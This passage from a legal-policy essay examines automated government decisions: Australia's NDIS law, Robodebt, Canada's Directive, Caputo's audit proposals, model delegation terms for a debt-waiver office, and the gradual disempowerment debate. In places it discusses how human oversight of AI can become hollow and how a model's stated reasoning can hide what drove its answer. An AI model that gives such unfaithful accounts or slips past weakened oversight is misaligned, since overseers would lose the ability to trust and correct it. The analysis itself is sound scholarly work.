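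The chief executive can't delegate her powers over automation. She must take all reasonable steps to ensure that programs do only what she could lawfully do, and she may replace a program's decision if she thinks it is wrong. Her annual report must describe the kinds of decisions she replaced. If the law already requires notice of a decision, the notice must state that a computer made the decision. In July the government added a requirement to publish the details of some arrangements at least seven days before they start. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), this gives people time to understand them. An independent review of the whole Act is due in 2029.

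Breaching the duty to take reasonable steps, or the duty to give notice, doesn't make a decision invalid. The government didn't want an administrative slip to cast doubt on thousands of payments a day. People can still seek judicial review, as the memorandum notes, but someone who discovers that the agency never tested its program can't win on that ground alone. She has to show another legal error in the decision about her, which is much harder.

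#### The critics' case

Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, said the bill's express authority to automate discretion was, to their knowledge, unprecedented in Australian law. They argued that disabled people's needs seldom fit predefined categories, and that someone should be able to consider those needs when the agency first makes a decision, without the disabled person having to ask for a review. They also objected that the minister could extend automation to any provision of the NDIS legislation, and that Parliament can't disallow the chief executive's instruments.

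The submission dates from May, before the government's amendments. Its argument that the whole scheme could in theory run automatically gives little weight to the rule that unlisted cases go to a person. Its criticism of the power to replace wrong decisions is stronger. Only the chief executive can use that power, and she doesn't have to consider requests to use it. If one automated claim decision in 10,000 were wrong, she would have 66 to correct every day. Staff can still correct some mistakes through the ordinary review process, but the Act creates no right of review where none existed.

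The paper also raises concerns about decisions that the agency doesn't regard as automated. Under plans announced in 2025, trained assessors would interview participants using a computerised tool, which would then generate a support plan. The assessors could ask for a new assessment with different inputs but couldn't amend the plan. An agency spokesperson denied that the system was automated, since people would conduct the interviews. The paper argues in response that a person's involvement makes a system less automated only if the person has real power over the outcome.

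These objections had little effect on the vote. People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) proposed an amendment to prohibit automated decision-making. According to The Medical Republic's *NDIS amendments “too far, too fast”*, a Senate committee received almost 5,000 submissions, most opposing the bill as it stood, but recommended that Parliament pass it.

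The Senate secured protections for people who owe the NDIS money. Under amendments summarised in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a reply, and explain how and why it decided to recover the money. It may also waive debts of up to $500, up from $200, if recovering them would cost too much. The summary lists no change to the automation provisions.

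### Robodebt and the missing framework

Australians are especially wary of automated debts because of Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. The government compared the annual income the tax office had recorded for benefit recipients with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match, it often divided the annual income evenly across the year and demanded repayment. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging gave her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have been earning while she claimed benefits. At least 450,000 people received wrong assessments, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

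Robodebt was unlawful, but a rule that machines may find facts while only people exercise discretion wouldn't have stopped it, because what someone earned in a particular fortnight is a question of fact. The scheme relied on an assumption about earnings that the legislation didn't allow, and left recipients to prove the assumption wrong.

A later Australian case better illustrates the concern about discretion. In 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion by providing that they "may" cancel certain jobseekers' payments, but nobody changed the government's software, which kept cancelling them automatically. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that these cancellations were unlawful.

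In July 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider legislating for a consistent framework for automation in its services, with clear routes to review, plain explanations of how systems work, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework in late 2024 and early 2025 and was still consulting in September 2026.

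That month Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to disclose where they use automated decision-making, people would have a quick and genuine right to review, and humans would oversee high-risk decisions, with power to override the system. The Ombudsman would supervise a public register of systems. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards.

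A register would fill a gap in disclosure. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that Australia's information regulator examined the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. None had published a policy on how it used the technology.

Chaney's override requirement is a response to a tool that classifies older people's needs for care funding. The tool became mandatory in November 2025. Human assessors entered the data but couldn't change the result, even when the tool placed some people in a lower category after their health had worsened. By the time of a Senate inquiry, the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate then passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgment instead of replacing it. By September the government had allowed overrides, but according to Chaney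 only where a result was "clearly incorrect".

Reform has gone less far in England and New Zealand, where the Law Commissions' reviews haven't yet led to legislation. If the UK Parliament adopted the Australian drafters' rule that a system needs express authority to make a decision, it would settle much of what the English commission considers unresolved about who may decide.

### Whether to reserve some decisions to people

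Some people would go further and reserve certain decisions for humans even if a legislature wanted to automate them. One argument is that mistakes harm benefit claimants, a minority with little political influence, while a government that needs to save money may want to automate for reasons unrelated to the quality of decisions. The disability bill passed despite thousands of objections. A later parliament can repeal such a law, but it can't quickly replace the experienced officials who left in the meantime.

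Another argument for human decisions is that a person about to lose her home is entitled to a decision from someone who understands what that means and will have to answer for it. This argument holds however accurate the machine is, but it is little help in determining which decisions need a human, since few people would insist on one for a late claim for a walking stick.

Elected legislators have a strong argument that they are better placed than judges to weigh the value of a human decision against its drawbacks, which may be serious. They can also learn from experience, as the Senate did with the aged-care tool. Suppose a language model reaches the wrong result in 5% of the debt-waiver office's files, while officials with 24 minutes for each file do so in 10%. Reserving every decision to officials would produce 2,000 more wrong decisions a year, and many of the people affected would be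 in hardship. A government that can't afford enough officials may also comply by having two of them sign everything, so a requirement that officials decide also needs rules about their time and authority.

A narrower proposal is to let software grant relief but reserve refusals to people. Brennan and colleagues recommended something similar when they exempted from their general ban discretion exercised to a person's clear and unambiguous benefit. If the office's model granted 16,000 applications and sent the other 24,000 to officials, reading those files at 24 minutes each would take 9,600 hours, or a year's work for six of the ten officials. No one would be refused a waiver unless a person had read their file. The public would bear the cost of wrong grants, and the office would need to check for them by sampling. The approach would work badly for decisions where one person gains at another's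 expense, such as planning permission.

In the UK, even a reservation Parliament adopted for itself would last only until a later Parliament repealed it. Courts could still give it some force by requiring clear words. They already presume that Parliament doesn't override fundamental rights with general language, and could likewise presume that a power to use computers doesn't extend to grave discretionary decisions. The 1998 Act would then cover the calculation of a pension, but a minister who wanted a language model to decide which families must repay a debt at the cost of their home would need express authority from Parliament.

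## Writing terms of delegation for an AI system

A statute that lets the debt-waiver office use a computer still leaves the office to decide what the computer may do, who checks it and when the arrangement ends. The office can set this out in written terms of delegation, as a minister might tell officials in writing which powers they may use. The terms can't give the office a power that the statute withholds, so an office with no power to automate its decisions can use them only to govern software that assists officials. Within that limit, an institution can hold itself to stricter rules than a court would enforce. A company can adopt similar terms even though courts don't review its choices as they would a minister's.

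### Lessons from supervising agencies

In his 2025 paper, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo asks when people who govern AI should let AI systems do some of that work. He draws his answers from American administrative law, which requires Congress to give an agency an intelligible principle when it delegates power. He thinks people should likewise delegate to an AI system only for specific and limited purposes. They might keep some matters largely for themselves, such as the most critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI.

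Courts often can't judge whether an agency's technical conclusions are right, but they can check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo suggests similar procedures for AI systems. He also wants AI systems that help write rules to consider public comments and respond to them, since the people affected often know things that the rule-maker doesn't. He regards delegation as more than a necessary evil, because a Congress that tried to do all the agencies' work would largely stop being a legislature.

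The lesson about reasons transfers least well to AI, because there is evidence that a model's stated reasoning can omit what changed its answer. Caputo hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will eventually reveal more about an AI system's reasons than anyone can learn about an official's.

Caputo applies the lessons to three decisions at AI companies. One is where to set the threshold of capability or risk at which a company must evaluate a system comprehensively. Given clear guidance, an AI system could research and propose a threshold, while an accountable person might still accept or reject it. Another is how to divide up red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. He thinks an AI system might allocate the testers' time better than people do, as long as it explains its allocation and a person approves any very large shift.

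The last application concerns access to computing power. Companies already use software to decide how much computing power a user's question gets. Caputo argues that if such access becomes essential to ordinary life, users may need procedural protection against losing it, as people who depend on public benefits do. Unlike in the other two examples, the people affected are outside the company and may have no say in how it divides its resources.

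Caputo calls his analysis preliminary. It offers no rules for deciding when to delegate, and he accepts that administrative law is a poor fit for many problems of AI governance. The US Supreme Court is also reconsidering some of the doctrines he borrows.

### A dossier, a trigger and an audit

Caputo's later article, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), is much more specific about what an agency should write down. It proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system that an American agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would join the administrative record, the file a court examines when someone challenges the agency.

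The documentation would begin with the system's role, including whether officials who may reject its output ever do so. It would then describe the data behind the system and how well it performs, overall and for different groups of people. The agency would record its attempts to make the system fail, the weaknesses it couldn't fix and why it went ahead anyway. A monitoring plan would cover changes in the world, since a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic may handle long COVID badly. The remaining entries would list the explanations the system can produce and their known limits, each change to the system, the officials responsible for it, and what the supplier's contract lets the agency inspect. A system that sorts post would need far less documentation than one that recommends refusing a benefit.

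Caputo's second proposal deals with updates. American agencies must usually give notice and invite comments before they amend a rule. If a new version of a model applies a different standard in practice, he argues, the agency has amended its rule even though the published words are the same. He would ask four questions about an update:

- Does it substantially change how often applications succeed, or for whom?
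- Does it change which facts drive the results?
- Does it work worse for some group, even if it is more accurate overall?
- Does it replace the basic design of the system, as opposed to retraining it?

An agency making a material change would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. Caputo describes this as lighter than a full round of public comments, but says the ordinary process for amending rules should apply when a model change alters the operative standard. It isn't entirely clear which changes would require the ordinary process.

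The third proposal, "deference to audit", would give agencies a reason to do all this. A court would presume the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept the dossier, tested and monitored its system, and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed. Agencies' own audit units would do the first checks. Agencies' inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could provide outside checks, and a central body would examine the systems with the greatest impact.

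Caputo proposes that a court that finds a system unlawful should often send the matter back without cancelling every decision, because cancelling millions of benefit awards could hurt people the flaw didn't affect. If the system had systematically refused eligible people, the court might have to cancel the decisions.

A court can appropriately defer to an audit on whether software works, but not on whether the agency had authority to let the software decide. The suspensions in *Barnard* would still have been invalid if an audit had found the port manager's work excellent. A court adopting Caputo's proposal would therefore have to decide separately whether the agency had authority, before giving the audit any weight.

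### Canada's Directive

In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already links the safeguards on a system to its likely effects. The directive took effect in 2019 and has changed several times. IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List* reported an update in summer 2025, and *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risks in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the date by which existing systems had to comply.

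Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive covers software that gives an official a score, a recommendation or even a summary of the applicant's information. The Directive still applies when an official is meaningfully involved in the decision, whereas under British data protection law such involvement takes a system outside the rules on automated decisions. The Directive doesn't cover software that only does calculations or applies a clear statutory rule, such as a minimum age. It also excludes some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, whose decisions affect most adults in the country.

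A department first completes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what it is doing to reduce that risk. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, the score puts the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
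| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

The level determines how far people must be involved. Under the 2023 text, software may make decisions at Levels I and II without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), citing that text, describes the upper levels the same way. The draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept this division. At the lower levels, people would take part in quality checks and be able to override the system. At the upper levels, they would review its output for accuracy and appropriateness.

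The explanation a department must give also depends on the level. At Level I, it publishes a general explanation. At higher levels, it must also give a meaningful explanation to anyone it refuses a benefit or service. The 2024 draft would require this explanation to cover the main factors behind the system's output and how officials used it. Qualified experts must review systems at Levels II to IV, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Under the 2023 text, the head of the department approves a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves a Level IV system.

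A department that doesn't know the answer to a scoring question must choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance about a risk can make a system look safer. Good safeguards can also lower the level. Suppose the debt-waiver office's system scored 92 of the 169 available risk points, or 54%, which is Level III. If the office earned at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it could lower its score by 15%, to about 78 points, or 46%, which is Level II. The office would then no longer need a person to make the final decision, because it had documented its safeguards well.

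Even at Level III, the 2023 text of the Directive doesn't set a minimum time that an official must spend on a file, so two officials with 4.8 minutes per application could satisfy its wording. The 2024 draft would at least require departments to record how often people override a system and to use the findings to correct it. The Treasury Board enforces the Directive, which requires departments to tell applicants about existing ways to challenge a decision but doesn't create a new one.

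### Terms for the debt-waiver office

The debt-waiver office can use parts of both schemes. Suppose that Parliament has authorised it to use a computer to grant waivers, that its model can safely grant 16,000 of the 40,000 applications a year, and that the other 24,000 need an official's decision. Its director might begin the terms of delegation by stating the power being delegated.

> 1. The model may grant a waiver where recovering the debt would cause undue hardship, but it may not refuse one. It may summarise any file and recommend a result to an official.

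This clause addresses the limits on subdelegation. It should cite the section of the Act that allows automated grants, because no English court has extended the *Carltona* principle to software. If the Act has no such section, the office would delete the clause's first sentence and use the model only for summaries and recommendations. The clause also repeats Parliament's purpose, so that nobody tells the model to save money or to imitate officials' past decisions.

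> 2. An official decides every application that the model does not grant. The model passes an application to a senior official if recovery might cause a household to lose its home, if the debt exceeds £10,000, or if the applicant may have obtained the money by deceit.

The model's sorting can't end anyone's application, unlike the officials' sorting in *Davis*, so a mistake delays a waiver but doesn't deny it. The list of cases reserved for senior officials follows the English decisions that match an official's rank to the gravity of the power. Deceit is on the list because a person needs to decide whether to refuse someone who would suffer hardship. If 5% of the model's grants were wrong and the average debt were £600, the office would lose £480,000 a year.

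> 3. The model applies only the published hardship policy. It grants a waiver if essential spending, including the cost of caring for relatives, exceeds 90% of a household's income. The director approves the policy, the prompt and the rate of wrong grants the office will accept.

Under *Mandalia*, applicants can insist that the office follow its published policy, and under *Lumba*, the office cannot rely on a secret policy that contradicts the published one. The last sentence makes the director responsible for the choice between kinds of error. Caputo warns of "value laundering", in which an agency presents a political choice as a technical result, and proposes that the agency record how it settled such choices.

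> 4. The application form includes a question about whether anything else makes repayment difficult. The model marks unusual answers for the official, who reads the applicant's own words and may depart from the policy. Arguments that the policy itself is wrong go to the director.

*British Oxygen* requires the office to listen to anyone with something new to say. An official will read every file that might end in refusal, so the marking is mainly there to give unusual files more time. The director sees arguments about the policy because nobody below her can change it.

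> 5. The official who decides an application signs the decision. She reads the applicant's letter and bank statements before she sees the model's recommendation. Managers allow an average of 24 minutes per file and ask for the same written reasons whether or not she agrees with the model.

Under *Morgan*, the official must appraise the evidence herself, and under *Lavender* she may not let someone else's view settle the matter. Regulators have begun to describe what such review requires. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, recommends looking at a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in its TechDispatch (2025), calls it a mistake to assume that human operators have the authority to decide or a proper means of overriding the system.

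Caputo would make officials justify the highest-stakes decisions in writing, and would treat an official who never overrides the system as evidence that it lacks real oversight. The clause requires reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one, because people accept more bad suggestions when rejecting one means extra work. An override count can also mislead, since an official who knows her manager watches it can reject a few recommendations at random. The office would learn more from having a senior official decide a sample of files blind.

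> 6. A refusal letter gives the official's own reasons, cites the evidence for them and answers the applicant's main points. A letter granting a waiver states that software made the decision. No letter announces a new general policy until the director has approved it.

A court would want the reasons to address the main disputed issues, and under *Chenery* and its English equivalents, an authority usually cannot substitute new reasons later. If the model drafts the letter, the official should check each citation against the file, as Caputo recommends.

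> 7. The office keeps a dossier on the system. For each application it also keeps the model's version, the prompt, every draft, and a log of who opened which documents and when. The supplier lets the office and its auditors test every version.

A claimant may depend heavily on such records, as the humanities grants case showed. The office should also save messages about the system. There is a precedent for the access clause in the 2023 text of the Canadian Directive, under which the government keeps the right to test proprietary software and to let outsiders audit it.

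> 8. The office must run each new version of the model on 1,000 past files before using it to decide applications. If more than 2% of the results change, beyond the old version's normal variation, the director must approve the new version, update the dossier and publish a notice at least seven days before it is used.

This clause keeps the choice of delegate with the office instead of its supplier. The contract would have to let the office stay on the old version while it tests the new one. The Canadian guide similarly treats better analytical capabilities or a new group of clients as a significant change, but not security patches or retraining that has no significant effect on how the system functions.

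The clause counts changed results because overall rates can hide them. Suppose the old and new versions each grant 400 of the 1,000 test files, but the new one grants 50 that the old one didn't and no longer grants 50 that it did. The success rate is still 40%, but one result in ten has changed. Across 40,000 applications, that would affect 4,000 people. The office should first run the old version twice on the same files to see how often its results differ between runs.

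> 9. These terms lapse after twelve months unless the director renews them after reading the error figures. The director may suspend the model at any time. The office keeps enough trained officials to decide urgent applications without the model.

The right to suspend the model means the office retains the power, although a similar right didn't make the dock labour board's delegation lawful, and such a right can't cure a defect in clause 1. The expiry date makes someone reconsider the arrangement every year, which also helps the office avoid fettering its discretion with an old commitment.

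#### What the terms would cost

Reading the 24,000 files takes 9,600 hours, and the extra time for unusual cases adds 1,800. A blind check of 400 of the model's grants adds 160. If 2,000 people ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, reviews add another 1,000. The total is 12,560 hours, so the office could manage with about eight officials instead of ten. That saves less than keeping just two officials to sign everything.

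The smaller staff would also be unable to keep up with applications if the director used the power to suspend the model. Eight officials can decide at most 32,000 applications a year at 24 minutes each, so a year without the model would leave at least 8,000 people waiting.

### Terms for a company

Most of these clauses would suit a company with small changes. An AI company that lets a model allocate red-teaming could state the purpose as finding the most dangerous weaknesses before release, and reserve for named people the decisions about whether to release and how much risk to accept. If its testers have 10,000 hours a quarter, the model could move a few hundred hours between subjects on its own, but a named manager would have to approve moving more than 2,000. Any tester who thought the model was neglecting a danger could take the concern to someone outside the product team. The terms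 would lapse with each new generation of the allocating model, because the company wrote them before anyone had tested the new model.

The obvious objection is that the law on fettering and subdelegation binds public authorities, so nobody can ask a court to quash a company's allocation because a manager rubber-stamped it. English courts can also hold a public authority to its own policy, as in *Mandalia*, but a company can usually rewrite its terms as soon as they become inconvenient.

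Other law fills part of the gap. The UK's rules on significant automated decisions apply to companies as well as public bodies, but only where, as the law firm Wiggin notes, nobody is meaningfully involved in a decision about a person. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says that an employer who relies on human involvement must apply it to every candidate, not just the high scorers. If a recruiter reads the top 100 of 1,000 applications and software rejects the rest, no human was involved in those 900 rejections. Canada has no general AI law for companies, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), although a privacy bill tabled in June 2026 includes some duties for automated decisions. None of this would cover the red-teaming example, because it involves no decision about an identifiable person.

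For decisions of that kind, a company has to give someone else the power to enforce its terms. It could promise customers in their contracts that a person will approve every release, or let an outside auditor publish breaches without its consent. It could also require its board to announce any change to the terms a month in advance. An auditor could start with the European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist on human oversight, which, according to the law firm DLA Piper, covers logs, escalation, appeals and operators' authority to suspend a system or disregard its output.

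Caputo's incentive is that deference to audit earns an agency gentler treatment in court. That incentive doesn't carry over to a company that faces no court review, because the company already avoids such scrutiny without deferring to audit. Customers, insurers or investors might reward the company in other ways, but there is little evidence yet that companies keep to voluntary terms when a rival is about to release first.

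### Paperwork and delay

An office can also comply with all nine clauses on paper while nobody exercises any judgment. Officials can open documents they don't read, and a director can renew the terms without looking at the error figures. Caputo is well aware of this danger and spends much of his article criticizing procedure. He cites the recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air, which changed one number but took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments and publish a 200-page preamble.

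His main reply is that checking software may cost less than checking people, relative to the work each does. An agency can reuse an audit across cases, and a sample of 400 decisions gives nearly the same precision for an office with 400,000 applications as for one with 40,000. He accepts that the proposal fails if auditing costs rise in step with the models' complexity.

Frequent updates could eliminate the saving from automation even in a small office. Suppose testing a new version and updating the dossier takes 500 hours. If the office does this once a year, it adds 45 seconds per application. If the supplier releases a version every month and the office tests them all, the work takes 6,000 hours a year, nearly as much as four officials work, so the office would do better to skip most releases.

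The best protection against empty paperwork is to include checks that the office can fail. A blind sample may show that the model is worse than the director hoped, and officials may miss a planted error. If a form asks officials whether they exercise independent judgment, they will nearly always answer yes. After a year, the director could also drop any document that nobody had used to correct a decision, change the system or answer a challenge.

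Delay is a more serious objection because it harms the applicants. Someone in hardship may prefer a fast decision that is right nine times in ten to a slightly more accurate one in six months. Caputo's air quality example doesn't resolve this objection, because writing a national rule is very different from deciding whether one person must repay £300. Whether the delay is justified depends on how long applicants wait, what happens to them in the meantime and how many mistakes the wait prevents.

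Suppose having a person read the 24,000 applications that the model doesn't approve adds a month's wait for those applicants and prevents 1,000 wrong refusals. The 16,000 people whose applications the model grants wouldn't have to wait. For each household spared a wrong refusal, 24 people would wait an extra month. That delay may not be justified if bailiffs keep calling and interest keeps mounting. It is much easier to justify if the office suspends recovery and interest from the day someone applies, so the director should add that to the terms if the statute allows it. Some people would then apply only to gain time, and the office would have to watch for them.

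## Would these rules prevent gradual disempowerment?

The nine clauses cover one office for one year. A director who reads the error figures and renews the terms with a slightly larger role for the model has done nothing wrong, and neither has a director in another department who does the same. But gradual disempowerment could follow if enough people make such choices. Kulveit and colleagues set out the idea in January 2025 as an argument about economies, cultures and states, and its connection to the rules on delegation, fettering and reasons is not obvious.

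### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The argument begins with the claim that governments and markets are "fairly aligned" with what people want, but only because people keep them that way. People do this partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions can't run without their work and thought. Even a dictator needs enough soldiers, clerks and taxpayers to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because no society has ever lacked it.

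AI could remove people's influence over the economy and the state by doing their work. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour. If AI takes over that labour, people will lose their wages and most of their say over what the economy produces. A government that raises its money from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. Replacing soldiers and police officers with obedient machines would remove their ability to refuse orders. Officials also use their own judgment when they apply the law, which keeps it closer to what people will accept.

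The debt-waiver office has this kind of protection today, though nobody designed it. If a minister wanted to refuse nearly everyone, ten officials would have to carry out the policy, and some of them would object, leak the instruction or resign. If a language model made the decisions, the minister would need only one person willing to change the prompt.

The rest of the argument is about why the loss might spread and last, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys its owner. Companies could spend their profits from automation on influencing politics and culture in its favour. A remedy in one area could cause trouble in another. If the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, for example, people would become dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Anyone who held back from automating would risk losing to competitors who didn't.

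By the end of gradual disempowerment, people would be unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In a comfortable version, crime is low, the economy grows and elections take place on time, but voters can't change much. In the worst version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues list laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions as a possible remedy, but they expect such limits to "serve mostly as stopgaps". The more a company could gain by ignoring a limit, the harder it would try to get round it. Countries that kept the limit might also fall behind those that didn't.

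### What critics dispute

Institutions may not broadly serve people even now. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 essay, cites research on 1,779 American policy issues, which found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. It also reports that the share of US adults with the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. If the essay is right, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume, but they are also less able to notice the loss and resist it.

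In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People normally argue about a new technology and organise for or against it, so he doubts that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The response to Australia's aged-care tool is a small example, since the Senate voted to restore assessors' judgment after people complained. Jedlička also thinks that serious conflict could begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people would act on what they expect from it. Warnings are spreading, and CBS News brought them to a general audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Jedlička's account makes a quiet, unopposed decline less likely, but the conflict he considers possible is hardly more comforting.

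In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power if AI were well aligned. He argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the people who own capital and run governments will go on doing so, and the likely result is extreme concentration of power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

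The difference matters less to an applicant at the debt-waiver office, who has no more say under a dozen executives and officials than she would under software. People can also keep a formal power long after they lose the real one. Much of British government still happens in the monarch's name, although the monarch decides almost none of it. This is an imperfect example of gradual disempowerment, because British monarchs lost their power partly to parliaments that had fought a civil war and deposed a king, rather than to helpful assistants.

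Davidson also argues that it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions from AI systems that are more competent and better motivated than people, and that a slow problem leaves time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. Whether people would respond well depends on whether they can act together. In a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the original paper's authors said the crux was whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. His example was an arms race between local governments that each have an excellent AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement or find cleverer ways to threaten each other.

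*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also makes recovery central to its definition of permanent disempowerment, which requires both that people lose their influence and that they have no realistic means of ever restoring it. By that definition, a rule that prevented very few transfers of decisions to AI could still be valuable if it kept a way to reverse them.

### The case for the legal rules

The best argument that public law could help has four premises.

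1. People lose influence partly because institutions transfer decisions from people to AI.
2. The rules on subdelegation, fettering and reasons limit those transfers.
3. The limits keep people in place who are able to decide otherwise.
4. Those people keep the institution steerable, meaning that the public can still change what it does.

If all four premises are true, the rules can protect people against only part of the problem, because the first premise includes the word "partly".

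#### Do people lose influence by transferring decisions?

In the humanities grants case, a few people and a chatbot took over choices that Congress had given to the agency's chairperson, so transfers of public decisions clearly happen. But public law has little to offer against the economic and cultural parts of the gradual disempowerment argument. A company that replaces its staff with AI transfers no public decision, yet its former employees still lose their wages and their power to strike. People who spend their evenings with an AI companion haven't delegated anything in the legal sense either.

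Even inside government, AI may redistribute discretion more than it removes it. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) found that inspectors, caseworkers and social-assistance officers still use their judgment when they work with algorithmic tools, especially to interpret results and handle exceptions. The paper also warns that discretion may move to places where fewer people can see it, which in the debt-waiver office would be the meeting where someone chooses the threshold. The finding that officials still use their judgment may not last, because it describes tools that handle repetitive tasks, and a language model can also interpret results and handle exceptions.

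#### Do the rules limit the transfers?

Courts mostly judge one decision or one scheme at a time. An applicant can argue that the office refused her unlawfully, but none of the three rules lets her object that it has already handed over too many other decisions. Sales worried about this kind of slow change in an earlier article, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), where he compared people to a frog in water that heats up too gradually to notice. He proposed that an expert commission of programmers, assisted by lawyers and ethicists, examine systems in the public interest before they are used. He also proposed letting people challenge a whole system in court at that stage.

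Those proposals would catch bad systems earlier, but a thousand systems could each pass the commission's examination and together leave people with very little to decide. Butler finds the English courts' approach to delegation too permissive, so they may miss even the bad systems.

Legislatures can also authorise any transfer they like, as Australia's did for much of its disability scheme. The rules still force the government to ask for express authority, which exposes the proposal to elected politicians, journalists and the people it affects, who can then organise the resistance that Jedlička expects. But the politicians consider each bill separately, usually with a budget to balance. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice about which laws to pass and how to write them.

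Most of these rules don't apply to firms. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and the same competition puts pressure on public bodies because they buy from firms and regulate them. Limiting only the state's use of AI could shift power towards companies. Suppose a regulator has enough staff to read 40,000 submissions a year, and the companies it regulates use AI to send 400,000. If only people may consider the submissions, the regulator will either add nine years of work to its backlog every year or stop reading most of them.

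The premise is therefore true only of some transfers within public bodies, and mainly of those that no legislature has approved.

#### Do the limits keep people who could decide otherwise?

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists time, information, incentives and cognitive engagement as what a person needs to contest a system's output. A court can require an official to read the evidence, and an office can give her 24 minutes to do it. Incentives are harder to guarantee. The acting chair of the humanities agency had the legal authority to refuse and disagreed with some of the choices, but still told DOGE's staff that it was their decision.

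Overseers may also come to rely on AI. The official who checks the debt-waiver model might use a second model to summarise the file, and an auditor might use a third to search the logs. If the first model makes 2,000 errors a year and each of two later checks catches 60% of the errors that reach it, independent checks would leave 320 errors. But if all three models come from one supplier and share a blind spot that accounts for half the errors, both checks would miss those 1,000 and reduce the other 1,000 to 160, leaving 1,160. Everyone involved could still sincerely report that two separate reviewers had approved the results.

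Relying on AI isn't always a failure of oversight. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, treats deference as neither inherently problematic nor a sign of disempowerment. It is concerned with teams of people and AI that outcompete people working alone because they are more efficient, even though their output consistently expresses different values. Caputo argues that AI could strengthen oversight by helping courts, legislators and the public question records far too large for them to read. A judge who refused all such help might understand less about an agency than one who accepted it. Oversight would be safer if overseers used AI from a different supplier than the agency's and checked some cases without AI.

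#### Do such people keep the institution steerable?

A director whose officials know the work can suspend a faulty model and have them decide the applications instead. They can also warn her when a new policy is hurting people. Because she has an alternative to the model, the supplier can't treat her as a captive customer.

The serious objection is that AI removes the government's dependence on its citizens, and formal control over decisions doesn't replace it. Even excellent officials would not restore the government's need for its citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI use, compares governments in this position to rentier states, which live on oil income instead of taxing their people's work and so have less reason to look after them. It claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty, which exaggerates conditions in some of its own examples,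 such as Saudi Arabia. The comparison is useful anyway, because a government could follow every rule about delegation and still care less each year about what its citizens think.

The paper recommends that legislatures pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. The money could support people who lost their wages. But a government that lived on the tax would depend on AI companies for its revenue and have citizens who depended on its payments, which would bring it closer to a rentier state than before.

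Legally requiring human decision-makers does itself make the government somewhat dependent on people. If only people may refuse a debt waiver, the government needs their cooperation to refuse one. Across thousands of offices, that would give many people the power to object. But unlike the state's need for workers and soldiers, which Parliament has never been able to legislate away, this dependence exists only because of a law that Parliament can repeal.

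### Ten lawful renewals

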